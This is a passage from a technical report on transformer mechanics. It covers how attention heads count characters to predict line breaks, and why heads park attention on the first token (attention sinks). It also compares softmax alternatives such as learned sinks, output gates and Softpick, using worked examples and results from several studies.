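Head 1 in layer 0, for example, attends to the newline for about four tokens and then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. While it attends to the newline, it promotes character counts of 5 to 20 and suppresses counts of 30 to 80. Once it stops attending to the newline, its default estimate is about 40. Tokens shorter than four characters shift the estimate towards 10 to 35, and tokens of five or more characters shift it upwards.

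This switch is too quick to result only from more tokens competing with the newline. If all the scores were fixed and the newline had 90% of the weight after four tokens, its weight would not fall to 10% until the line had 324 tokens. The newline's score must therefore fall relative to the others as the line gets longer.

### Two heads on one line

Suppose the line "element with atomic number 13, also called" splits into eight tokens of 7, 5, 7, 7, 3, 1, 5 and 7 characters, counting the spaces before words. Two invented heads process this line, head A with $s = 2$ and $r = 4$, and head B with $s = 6$ and $r = 8$. In each head, the newline's weight $a$ falls by $1/r$ with every token after the first $s$. The remaining weight spreads evenly over the last $r$ tokens of the line, or over the whole line if it has fewer than $r$ tokens.

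If the newline has a value of $4s$ and a token of length $\ell$ has a value of $4s + r\ell$, the head's estimate is

$$4s + (1 - a)\,r\,\bar{\ell}$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length of the tokens that share the remaining weight. The combined estimate in the table is A's estimate plus the amount by which B exceeds its starting value of 24.

| Line so far ends with | True count | A: newline weight | A: estimate | B: newline weight | B: estimate | Combined |
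|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "with" | 12 | 1.00 | 8 | 1.00 | 24 | 8 |
| "number" | 26 | 0.50 | 21 | 1.00 | 24 | 21 |
| the comma | 30 | 0.00 | 26 | 1.00 | 24 | 26 |
| "called" | 42 | 0.00 | 24 | 0.75 | 34.5 | 34.5 |

Head A tracks the first six tokens, but its estimate then drops from 26 to 24 because the latest tokens are shorter. Head B does not respond until the seventh token, and its estimate rises after that. Multiplying the number of tokens by four would give 8, 16, 24 and 32, so the length correction helps. The final estimate is still too low, partly because head A no longer attends to the long words at the start of the line.

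The real heads write vectors instead of single numbers. As the count grows, each layer-0 head's average output moves along an almost straight line, but different heads move in different directions and at different points in the text line, so their sum traces a curve. A later component can read the count from the sum's position on that curve. Heads in layer 1 repeat the process, using the layer-0 estimate as well as token lengths.

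Gurnee and colleagues tested how well the heads' summed output predicted the true character count. Five layer-0 heads accounted for 93% of the variation in the count ($R^2 = 0.93$), and eleven heads across the first two layers accounted for 97%. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the typical errors would be about 11 and 7.5 characters, so even the better estimate could be off by a word. They left out the MLPs, which affected the count about a quarter as much as attention did.

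Freezing the attention pattern would obscure this count, as it does for a head that counts with BOS. On the complete line, a calculation with frozen attention attributes 18 of head B's 34.5 characters to the newline, but it treats the attention weight of 0.75 as fixed, even though this contribution depends on the line's length through that weight.

### Comparing the count with the line width

Each newline token stores the width of the line it ends. A partly different set of heads computes this width, apparently by a similar method. Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, but suggest it could take the largest or give more weight to recent ones.

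At least one of these width heads also has an unrelated function. Luger and colleagues found that it connects the parts of long words and years that the tokenizer splits in two. In 1776, for example, it attends from "776" back to "1". When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that had not been apparent from its attention patterns or QK attributions.

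Other heads, called boundary heads, compare the current count with the stored width. Gurnee and colleagues found them using the QK attributions of Kamath and colleagues. In one case, the strongest key feature indicated a previous line of 40 to 60 characters, and the strongest query feature indicated a current line of 35 to 50. A boundary head attends to the earlier newline when the current count is slightly below that line's width.

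To do this, the head's query and key matrices rotate the curve for counts relative to the curve for widths. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and a width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the head's matrices transform them, the similarity reaches almost 1 when the width exceeds the count by a particular offset. A simplified version puts a count $i$ and a width $k$ on a circle, at angles $\theta i$ and $\theta k$, and rotates one of them by $\theta\varepsilon$. The attention score is then proportional to

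$$\cos\big(\theta\,(k - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

The score peaks when $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line width. If the model stored the count and the width as single numbers, the score would depend on their product, which grows with the count instead of peaking near the boundary.

Because the model packs 150 counts into six dimensions, the similarity falls away from the peak and then partly recovers at larger distances, forming smaller peaks. Softmax reduces the effect of these smaller peaks because the newline gets little weight unless its score is high enough to compete with all the other tokens together. Softmax similarly reduces the effect of mismatches in the heads that check whether a banana is yellow.

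One boundary head cannot measure the remaining space precisely. The first of three boundary heads in the same layer gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Its output changes most between 0 and 10 characters and between 15 and 20, while the second head's changes most between 10 and 20 and the third's between 5 and 15. Together, the three outputs distinguish all these distances. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the resulting estimate with the average for a different distance, the probability of a newline changed accordingly.

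Later features combine the remaining space with the length of the expected word. The model represents these two lengths in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary correctly ranked a position that needed a newline above one that didn't in 91% of comparisons. Some errors occurred when the model expected the wrong word.

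### Distracting the heads with "@@"

Gurnee and colleagues then looked at how the heads involved in counting behave in other kinds of text. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attended instead to "@@", which marks positions in git diffs (lists of changes to a program's code). The text to be counted may start after this marker.

They inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, where it has no such meaning, without changing the line length. The insertion split the heads' attention between the previous newline and "@@" and disrupted the model's newline prediction.

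To check whether any odd insertion would disrupt the newline prediction, the paper tested 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Most had a moderate effect, and a newline usually remained the most likely next token. A few disrupted the prediction much more, and most of these, including ">>", "}}" and "||", resemble code or delimiters. Half of the 180 strings repeated a single character, which made no clear difference.

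The strings that diverted more attention also tended to change the newline's probability more. This supports the proposed mechanism, but it is only a correlation, and a code delimiter could also affect the prediction in other ways. A more direct test would keep "@@" in the prompt and restore the affected heads' original attention weights on the other tokens. If the diverted attention caused the error, the newline prediction should recover.

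The effect also appeared when the model was explicitly asked to compare the lengths of two lines. Inserting "@@" into a line could make it seem shorter, as if the model counted only the text after the marker. If that text was longer than the other line, the model correctly chose the other line as shorter.

### Looking for the same mechanism in open models

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested several families of open models. They measured how often each model predicted a newline where one was due, and how well a linear probe could recover the character count from a single layer:

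| Model | Newline accuracy | Best probe $R^2$ | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 11 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 0.74 | 3 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% across four sizes | 0.36 | 6 |

The stronger models had smooth, helix-like curves similar to Haiku's. Size alone did not explain the differences, since even the largest GPT-2 did much worse than Pythia 410M. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that training data matters more. A recoverable character count is also not enough for accurate newline prediction, since the probe worked about equally well in both Pythia models but the larger one predicted newlines far more accurately.

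In these models, the count was never clearest in the first two layers, where Haiku computes a good estimate. The difference is hard to interpret because every document had a width of 150 characters. The number of characters remaining was therefore always 150 minus the count, and a probe could have used either quantity. Sinii and Balagansky did not examine individual attention heads or repeat the "@@" test.

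An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B gives some evidence that the count affects behaviour. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that the model missed the target width by 13.5 characters on average. Fine-tuning it on the correct output reduced the error to 4.6. Fine-tuning it to bring its internal count closer to an ideal helix, without training on the output, reduced the error to 7.3. However, copying the improved representation back into the original model did not reproduce the gain, so the training must also have changed something else that helped.

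Models represent some other ordered quantities with a similar geometry. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, found nearly one-dimensional arrangements for bracket depth and table columns in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B, but no orderly curve for the size of numbers. For code indentation, heads in Qwen3-4B rearranged the representation much more than heads in the Gemma models did. Bassi and Tomar did not test whether the models' output depended on these arrangements or on how the heads changed them.

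The closest match to the boundary heads is a set of three heads in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 70B. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) studied them in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* by asking the model to write sentences with a given number of words. The heads read the target length from the prompt, and each responded most strongly at a different stage of the sentence. Their combined output was largest just before the sentence ended.

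The same heads also work when the model has to infer the length from the prompt. In prompts that list random strings of equal length, the model stores that length at the closing delimiter of each string, much as Haiku stores line width at newlines. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activity at two delimiters with activity from a prompt with shorter strings, and the model then ended the next string at about the shorter length. In two of the three heads, the query for the current position best matched the key for an equal target length. In the third, it best matched the key for a longer target length, an offset like those of Haiku's boundary heads. They did not study which heads compute the current position, so they did not test for newline-anchored counting.

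## Why heads park attention on the first token

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to BOS. They measured the head's value vectors and found that the one for BOS was the shortest and the one for the apostrophe was the longest.

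A head in Llama 2-7B switches in a similar way between kinds of text. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found that head 25 in layer 16 attends to many different tokens in computer code, but in Wikipedia articles it puts most of its weight on the first token. They call the head active on code and dormant on prose. Setting its output to zero made the model clearly worse at predicting code but barely affected its predictions on Wikipedia.

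Both heads use the first token as an attention sink, a position that receives attention a head has no other use for.

### Attending to a value of almost zero

A head's attention weights must sum to one, but the head can still write almost nothing by putting its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. This is called abstention.

Suppose a head like the one in Gemma reads 100 tokens. BOS has a score of 8 and a value of length 0.1, and each ordinary token has a score of 0 and a value of length 1. An apostrophe has a score of 14 and a value of length 10. (These numbers are invented.)

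| Text | Weight on BOS | Weight on the apostrophe | Length of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No apostrophe | 0.968 | none | At most 0.13 |
| Apostrophe as the previous token | 0.002 | 0.997 | About 10 |
| No apostrophe, BOS removed | none | none | Up to 1 |

In the first row, 97% of the attention produces about 1% of the output it would produce if it were on an apostrophe. In the last row, removing BOS multiplies every other weight by 31, and the previously silent head outputs the average of all the ordinary tokens.

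A head could also stay silent if the values it attends to cancelled out, but this becomes harder as the sink's weight grows. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that if a sink has a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$, no value is longer than $V$, and the output is no longer than $\delta$, then the sink's value $v_s$ satisfies

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}$$

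Suppose a head puts 95% of its attention weight on the sink and no value vector is longer than 1. If the head's output has length at most 0.1, the sink's value vector can be no longer than 0.16.

### How common sinks are

Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in 2023, while studying how to run language models on very long streams of text. A model can save memory by discarding the stored keys and values of old tokens. They found that discarding the first few tokens made performance collapse, and that keeping those tokens prevented the collapse. The last row of the table suggests that this happens because heads whose output had been close to zero begin to produce larger outputs. Other researchers had described similar patterns in 2019 as "null attention" and "no-op" heads. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies and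 reports sinks in image and multimodal models too.

Barbero and colleagues found that 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model had an average weight on BOS above 0.8. The share was 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a looser threshold of 0.3 in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* and found first-token sinks in 99% of heads in Llama 3 8B, 97% in Mistral 7B and 77% in GPT-2 XL. The figure for Llama 3 fell only to 91% on random tokens, so sinks do not depend on meaningful text.

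### A task that softmax cannot solve without a sink

These observations do not establish that a head needs a sink to keep its output near zero, but *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves this for one simple task.

Each sequence starts with BOS and has one trigger token at a random position. Three entries of a token's vector mark it as BOS, the trigger or an ordinary token. The other entries are random numbers, except in BOS, where they are zero. The model must output the average of all the tokens so far, including the trigger but not BOS, when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position. For the sequence BOS, $a$, $b$, $t$, $c$, where $t$ is the trigger, the correct outputs are 0, 0, 0, $(a+b+t)/3$ and 0.

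Ran-Milo measures a model by its largest error at any position in any allowed sequence. The main result is that as this error approaches zero in a one-layer softmax model, the weight on BOS approaches 1 at every non-trigger position, except in a share of sequences that also approaches zero.

The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. At the first position, BOS can attend only to itself, and the output must be zero. BOS's value is therefore close to zero.
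2. Suppose an ordinary token $a$ gets substantial weight at a position where the output must be zero. Other tokens cannot be relied on to cancel its contribution, because the output must also be zero in very short texts such as BOS, $a$. Adding tokens can only lower $a$'s weight, so its contribution stays close to zero in longer texts. Since its weight is substantial, its value must be close to zero.
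3. A token's value is the same whichever position attends to it. In the text BOS, $a$, $t$, the output at the trigger is therefore close to a multiple of $t$'s value, whatever $a$ is.
4. The correct output is $(a+t)/2$. If step 2 applies to more than a negligible share of sequences, it applies to two tokens that differ clearly in one of their random entries. The model would have to give different outputs for them, in a direction that a multiple of $t$'s value cannot supply.

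The argument needs one more step for positions after the trigger. The trigger's value cannot be close to zero, because the model must output the trigger itself when it directly follows BOS. Later positions must therefore give the trigger almost no weight, and the rest of the argument still applies.

The proof uses only two properties of softmax: the weights add up to at least some fixed positive amount, and adding a token never raises another token's weight. Entmax, which can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, also has both properties, so using it would not remove the need for a sink on this task.

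ReLU attention has no such constraint. It replaces negative scores with zero and, in Ran-Milo's version, divides by the number of tokens so far, not counting BOS. Ran-Milo builds a head whose query is zero everywhere except at the trigger, so every weight is zero at the other positions. At the trigger position, the trigger and every ordinary token get a score of 1 and BOS gets 0, so in the example above $a$, $b$ and $t$ each receive a weight of one third. The head solves the task exactly and never attends to BOS.

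Ran-Milo also trained models on sequences of 16 tokens. In 1,000 test sequences with the trigger in the eighth position, a one-layer softmax model put nearly all its attention weight on BOS at every position except the trigger, while a ReLU model put almost none there. Every head developed a sink in a softmax model with two layers of two heads, but only some did in a model with four layers of four heads.

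The theorem for models with several layers is much weaker. It guarantees a strong sink in at least one layer and at one position, if the trigger is the third token or later. The proof uses only the second token, which can attend to BOS and itself. If each of $D$ layers leaves a share $\varepsilon$ of the weight on the token itself, at least $\varepsilon^D$ of its content reaches the output. For ten layers and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is one part in ten billion, so the argument applies only to models with an even smaller error.

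The theorems also cover only transformers with one head per layer and no MLPs or residual connections, though the multi-layer experiments did include residual connections. An MLP could erase an unwanted average after a head had written it, which would give the model an alternative to a sink. Real language models also don't have to output exactly zero, and a small amount of noise from an idle head may do little harm. Still, the theorems show that normalization alone can make a sink necessary, whatever the training method.

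### Do sinks stop tokens from blending together?

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks form because they help the whole network. Attention averages information from different tokens, and many layers of averaging can make the tokens' vectors too similar. A head that attends to BOS adds little to this mixing.

To test this in Gemma 7B, they changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread to other tokens' vectors. The change spread much further when they removed BOS. They also derived a bound on this spread that sums the products of attention weights along every route between two tokens. The bound treats the weights as constants, so, like a frozen attention pattern, it leaves out how the changed word affects where heads attend.

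They predicted from the bound that sinks would be more common in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. The Llama 3.1 figures fit the first prediction. To test the second, they trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same amount of data but with different text lengths. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128-token texts and much more common in those trained on longer texts.

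The abstention explanation also predicts that models trained on longer texts will have more sinks. With 10,000 ordinary tokens in the invented example, BOS's weight would fall from 0.97 to 0.23, so a head that needs to abstain in long texts must learn a higher score for BOS. The removal test does not separate the explanations either, because a head that abstains by attending to BOS starts averaging over the other tokens when BOS is removed. Removing BOS can also damage a model in other ways. In a small model trained with BOS always in first place, removing it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

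Single-layer models are a better test because they have no later layers in which mixing could build up. Ran-Milo's one-layer model developed sinks, and so did one that Guo and colleagues trained to copy the previous token after certain letters. Sinks can therefore arise without excessive mixing across layers, although reduced mixing may still help explain why deep models have so many.

### Sinks as learned key biases

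Gu and colleagues describe the first token's key as a bias that raises that token's score for almost any query. In Llama 3 8B this key is unusually short, but it still gets the highest score because it points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries.

They tested this idea by training small language models of about 60 million parameters, not counting the token embeddings. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step training run. In some models, they gave every head an extra learned key that belonged to no token, and fixed the length of its value:

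| Value of the extra key | Heads with a sink on the extra key | Heads with a sink on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| No extra key | none | 18.2% |
| Zero | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| Length 1 | 70.0% | 0.1% |
| Length 5 | 44.4% | 3.7% |
| Length 20 | 1.5% | 25.9% |

All five models predicted text about equally well. The sinks moved to the extra key when its value was small and back to the first token when that value was large. A sink therefore requires a key that scores highly and a value that has little effect, but not the first token's content.

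Further experiments by Gu and colleagues point to normalization as a cause. When they computed each weight independently with a sigmoid function, the share of heads with sinks fell from 18.2% to 0.4%. It rose to 30.2% when they divided the sigmoid weights by their sum. In models with 1 billion parameters, unnormalized sigmoid attention reduced the share from 45.1% to 2.5% and slightly increased prediction loss.

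Guo and colleagues explain how training could produce both the high score and the small value. If a head's output is not useful in some context, training shifts its attention to whichever token does the least harm. The more attention that token gets, the more harm its value can do, so training shrinks the value. This makes the token an even better place for unneeded attention. In checkpoints of the language model OLMo-7B, the attention weight on sink tokens in one layer rose early in training, and their values then shrank.

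The mathematical model that Guo and colleagues use to derive this process also has perfect solutions without a strong sink. The apparent conflict with Ran-Milo's theorem comes from different assumptions. Guo and colleagues treat the number of times each token appears as fixed, so BOS can have a value that cancels the other tokens' contribution. In Ran-Milo's task the other tokens vary at random, so no fixed value can cancel their contribution.

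### How GPT-2 marks the first position

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces how the smallest GPT-2 produces its sink. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. The first layer's MLP turns the vector for position 1 into one with a few extremely large entries. Later heads add a constant vector, the query bias, to every query. Their key matrices turn the large entries into a key that matches this bias, which raises the first token's score by the same amount for every destination token.

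They tested the circuit on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, covering prose, mathematics and code. The table gives the average weight on the first position, measured from the second half of each text:

| Change to the model | Weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Erase the first token's embedding | 0.561 |
| Replace position 1's vector with position 2's | 0.017 |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 in the first MLP's output | 0.035 |
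| Set the query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Disconnect the keys from the three largest entries | 0.367 |
| Disconnect the keys from three random entries | 0.563 |

The sink thus depends on the position, not on which token occupies it. About 45% of the sink remains without the query biases, so other parts of the circuit also contribute to it.

Many models have sinks but no query bias or position vectors, so they must do this differently. When Gu and colleagues tested texts of one repeated token, GPT-2 XL still had sinks in 62% of its heads, while Llama and Mistral models had none. Llama and Mistral models have no separate vector for each position, so identical tokens get identical internal vectors, and nothing distinguishes the first one. In normal text, Mistral 7B marks its sinks with large vectors. By layer 2, the vectors for BOS and the first newline are hundreds of times as long as the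 median token's, according to *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026).

Ran-Milo and colleagues present their circuit as an account of how GPT-2 forms a sink, not why it does, so the circuit is compatible with both the abstention and the reduced-mixing explanations.

### Sinks that do write something

Not every sink has a small value vector. Fesser and colleagues distinguish sinks that keep a head's output near zero from broadcast sinks, whose value vectors are of normal size, though the attention pattern looks the same in both cases. If most tokens attend to a broadcast sink, the head adds nearly the same vector to all of them.

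They found both kinds in DINOv2, a family of models that process images. Silent sinks, whose values were less than a fifth of the usual length, were most common in the early and middle layers, and broadcast sinks were most common in deeper layers. Setting a silent sink's value to zero barely changed the model's final representation of the image, but replacing it with an ordinary token's value disrupted that representation. Setting a broadcast sink's value to zero also disrupted the representation.

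Replacing a broadcast sink's value with one from another image had much less effect. The tested heads therefore seem to add a vector that is largely the same for every image, more like a constant bias than a summary of the image's content.

This evidence does not carry over directly to language models. In a model that reads left to right, BOS comes before the rest of the text, so its value is always the same. A head could use BOS to add a constant vector, but only a later sink could broadcast information about the text. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that punctuation marks can act as sinks and often collect information from the words before them. It also reports that the first token in DeepSeek-V4 can still receive substantial attention despite the model's built-in sink.

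### Reading a large weight on BOS

In the invented Gemma-like head, an apostrophe needs a score of about 8 to get half the weight, because BOS contributes almost all of the rest of the softmax sum. BOS's score sets the head's threshold, as the learned sink does in the bracket-counting model. The threshold may also be nearly constant in real heads. Guo and colleagues ran OLMo on 128 versions of a short text, each with a different token added at the end. In the layer they examined, the sinks' scores varied much less than those of other tokens.

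A weight of 0.97 on BOS can therefore mean that no other token scored highly enough. Freezing the attention pattern keeps the weights but not the comparison that produced them. Suppose the pattern is frozen on the text without an apostrophe, and the previous token is then changed to an apostrophe. The frozen head gives the apostrophe a weight of 0.0003, so it adds 0.003 to the output. In the real head it would add about 10. Attribution methods that multiply frozen weights by values are also unlikely to flag the head, because BOS's contribution is close to zero.

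The recorded weights also make it hard to see how close a head was to becoming active. If one ordinary token scores 4 instead of 0, BOS's weight falls only from 0.97 to 0.95. But if an earlier component adds 5 to that token's score, the token gets 72% of the attention, while a token that started at 0 would get only 5% after the same increase. An analyst can tell these cases apart by recording each token's score relative to BOS's.

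A large weight on BOS doesn't always mean that a head is inactive until a particular token appears. Some heads may contribute little on any text. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that some heads with strong sinks are expendable even in models that depend on BOS itself. In other heads, the exact weight on the sink matters, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the weight on a newline to count characters.

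Setting the sink's value to zero, as Fesser and colleagues did, can show whether the model uses what the head copies from it. An analyst has to run the head on different kinds of text to find out whether it is ever active, since the code head in Llama 2-7B, for example, would look useless if tested only on Wikipedia.

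## Letting a head attend to nothing: changes to the softmax denominator

A head with nothing to contribute needs a sink because its attention weights must sum to one. Researchers have trained language models without this constraint, and comparing them with ordinary models tests how much it matters.

Richter and Wattenhofer (2020) pointed out in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* that positive weights that sum to one keep a head's output inside the region that its value vectors enclose. With two source tokens, A and B, the output always lies on the line segment between their values, so the head can output zero only if that segment passes through the origin.

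### Five changes and a two-token example

Evan Miller proposed the simplest change in 2023, which is to add one to the softmax denominator. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, use a learned version:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Each head learns its own sink score $b$, and setting $b$ to 0 gives Miller's formula. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) describes the added term as an extra slot whose key belongs to no token and whose value is zero. The bracket-counting model has the same kind of sink.

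Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, use a rectified softmax, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$w_j = \frac{\max(e^{s_j}-1,\,0)}{\sum_k |e^{s_k}-1|}$$

A token with a negative score gets no weight but still adds to the denominator, so the weights can sum to less than one.

Sigmoid and ReLU attention compute each weight without summing over scores. Sigmoid attention sets $w_j = 1/(1+e^{-s_j})$. ReLU attention sets $w_j = \max(s_j, 0)$, which some versions divide by the number of tokens $n$.

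Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, keep softmax and multiply the head's output $o$ by a gate:

$$o' = \sigma(W_g\,x)\odot o$$

Here $x$ is the destination token's vector after rescaling, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The gate can be one number for the whole head or a separate number for each entry of the head's output.

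The table gives the weights of A and B under each rule. For the gate, it multiplies the softmax weights by 0.1.

| Rule | Neither matches (scores −3, −3) | Only A matches (2, −3) | Both match (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| One added to the denominator | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.88, 0.01 | 0.47, 0.47 |
| Learned sink, $b = 1$ | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.73, 0.00 | 0.42, 0.42 |
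| Softpick | 0, 0 | 0.87, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Sigmoid | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.88, 0.05 | 0.88, 0.88 |
| ReLU, divided by $n$ | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Softmax with an output gate of 0.1 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.00 | 0.05, 0.05 |

All the changes allow the attention weights to sum to something other than one, but under most of them, raising one token's score still lowers the weights of the others. When B's score rises from −3 to 2, A loses roughly half its weight under every rule except sigmoid and ReLU, where A's weight stays the same.

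In the three-token head from the start of this report, whose values were 10, 4 and 0, raising C's score from 0 to 2 lowered the output from 7.63 to 4.84. With 1 added to the softmax denominator, the output still falls, from 7.00 to 4.58. With sigmoid weights, it stays at 11.73, because C's value is 0 and its score doesn't change the other tokens' weights.

As in the bracket-counting model, an added sink score acts as a gate. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* shows that a head with a sink score writes the ordinary softmax output multiplied by

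$$\sigma\Big(\ln \sum_k e^{s_k} - b\Big)$$

This gate opens when the source tokens score highly enough. The gate that Qiu and colleagues use depends only on the destination token's vector, so in the last row of the table it stays at 0.1 even when A matches. An output gate has to use what earlier layers have written at the destination to predict whether the head will find anything useful.

### Output gates in models of up to 15 billion parameters

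Qiu and colleagues trained models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token, on 400 billion tokens. They compared several kinds of gate:

| Gate | Attention on the first token | Average of each layer's largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Separate number for each entry of each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
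| One number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Same gate for all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Gate on the values instead of the output | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Learned constant that ignores the input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Gate limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The sink almost disappeared only when each head had its own gate that could close nearly completely and depended on the destination token. This fits the view that sinks silence particular heads at particular positions. Gating the values reduced very large activations by almost 90% but left much of the sink, so a model can have a sink without such activations.

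Most of the perplexity improvement did not require removing the sink. A gate shared by all heads achieved 85% of the best gate's improvement while 30% of the attention still went to the first token. Rescaling each head's output to a standard size, without any gate, achieved 68% of that improvement, even though rescaling makes it harder for a head to write almost nothing. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to nonlinearity, because a gate or rescaling step between the value and output matrices lets the head compute more complicated functions.

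Using a separate gate for each entry also makes the head harder to interpret, because the value and output matrices no longer combine into a fixed OV circuit. The head's output after attending to a given token then depends on the destination token too, so an analyst cannot tabulate it in advance. By contrast, a single number per head changes only the size of the output.

In the longest training run, which used 3.5 trillion tokens and a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the gate lowered perplexity from 6.180 to 6.130 and largely removed spikes in training loss. In a deeper model of the same size, trained on 1 trillion tokens, the gated version trained successfully at a learning rate at which the ordinary version failed.

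The effect of gating on long texts depended on how the team extended the model's context. After further training on texts of 32,000 tokens, the gated model scored 79.8 and the ordinary model 79.5 at that length on RULER, a set of long-text tasks. The team then used YaRN to stretch the context to 128,000 tokens without retraining. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary model 31.7. At 32,000 tokens, their scores fell to 72.9 and 37.9. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model's sink cannot adapt to the changed position encoding. The near-equal scores before the change give little reason to think that sinks themselves harm long-context use.

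### Softpick removes sinks but scales poorly

Zuhri and colleagues compared several changes in short training runs of a 340-million-parameter model. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 0.3 of its attention on average. Kurtosis measures how extreme the outliers among the activations are.

| Attention | Heads with a sink | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
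| Softmax | 34.9% | 6,453 | 271 |
| One added to the denominator | 16.4% | 574 | 84 |
| Learned sink, as in gpt-oss | 8.8% | 1,800 | 107 |
| Output gate | 2.0% | 136 | 49 |
| Softpick | 0.0% | 282 | 59 |
| Rectified only | 25.6% | 11,055 | 312 |

The "rectified only" version omits negative scores from Softpick's denominator as well as its numerator. A head can then output zero if no token has a positive score, but otherwise its weights still sum to one. Sinks remained common, which suggests that heads need to be able to lower the total weight gradually. Zuhri and colleagues also suspect that some heads stop producing output early in training and cannot recover, because negative scores receive no training signal.

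These runs were too short to compare the models' abilities, so the team also trained Softpick and softmax models for longer. At 340 million parameters and 52 billion tokens, Softpick removed all the sinks, reduced kurtosis from 33,511 to 341, and ended with a training loss within 0.004 of softmax's. At 1.8 billion parameters and 104 billion tokens, it still removed the sinks, but the gap in loss grew to 0.12. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, was 43.5% with Softpick and 49.4% with softmax.

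One reason may be that an irrelevant token with a very low score adds nearly one to the denominator in Softpick, but almost nothing in softmax. Suppose one token scores 5 and 1,000 others score −5. The matching token gets 0.96 of the weight under softmax but only 0.13 under Softpick, and lowering the other scores further doesn't raise the Softpick weight. The irrelevant tokens get no weight, so they don't blur the output, but the output becomes very weak. Zuhri and colleagues call this underscoring and suspect that it limits retrieval from long texts. On a passkey test with about 4,200 tokens, Softpick succeeded 66.5% of the time, compared with 70.5% for softmax.

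Another possible cause is the number of heads that write nothing on at least 95% of tokens. By the end of training, these made up 9% of heads in the smaller Softpick model and 21% in the larger one. Zuhri and colleagues call such heads dead, but removing them from the smaller model raised its perplexity from 26 to 65, so many of them must have been important on the few tokens where they were active. Removing them from the larger model had little effect.

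### Separating abstention from noise filtering

Gates can also act on each value before the head averages them. If token $j$ has attention weight $w_j$ and its value has a gate $g_j$, Wang shows that

$$\sum_j w_j\,g_j\,v_j = Z \sum_j \frac{w_j\,g_j}{Z}\,v_j, \qquad Z = \sum_j w_j\,g_j$$

The fractions $w_j g_j / Z$ sum to one. A value gate therefore has the same effect as redistributing the attention and then multiplying the whole output by $Z$. Suppose A and B have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and gates of 0.9 and 0.1. Then $Z$ is 0.58, and the output is the same as if A had received 0.93 of the attention and B 0.07, with the result multiplied by 0.58.

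To test redistribution alone, Wang trained models whose gates changed the attention weights but kept their total at one. The gates stayed almost fully open, and the average loss changed by no more than 0.0017. This kind of gate cannot remove an unwanted value, because any weight it takes from one value goes to the others.

Wang distinguishes two abilities that ordinary softmax attention lacks, abstention and noise filtering. Noise filtering means reducing a value because of its content. Values contain noise because a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features overlap.

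The main experiment gave each ability its own mechanism. For abstention, Wang used a learned sink score. For filtering, Wang used one of two value gates:

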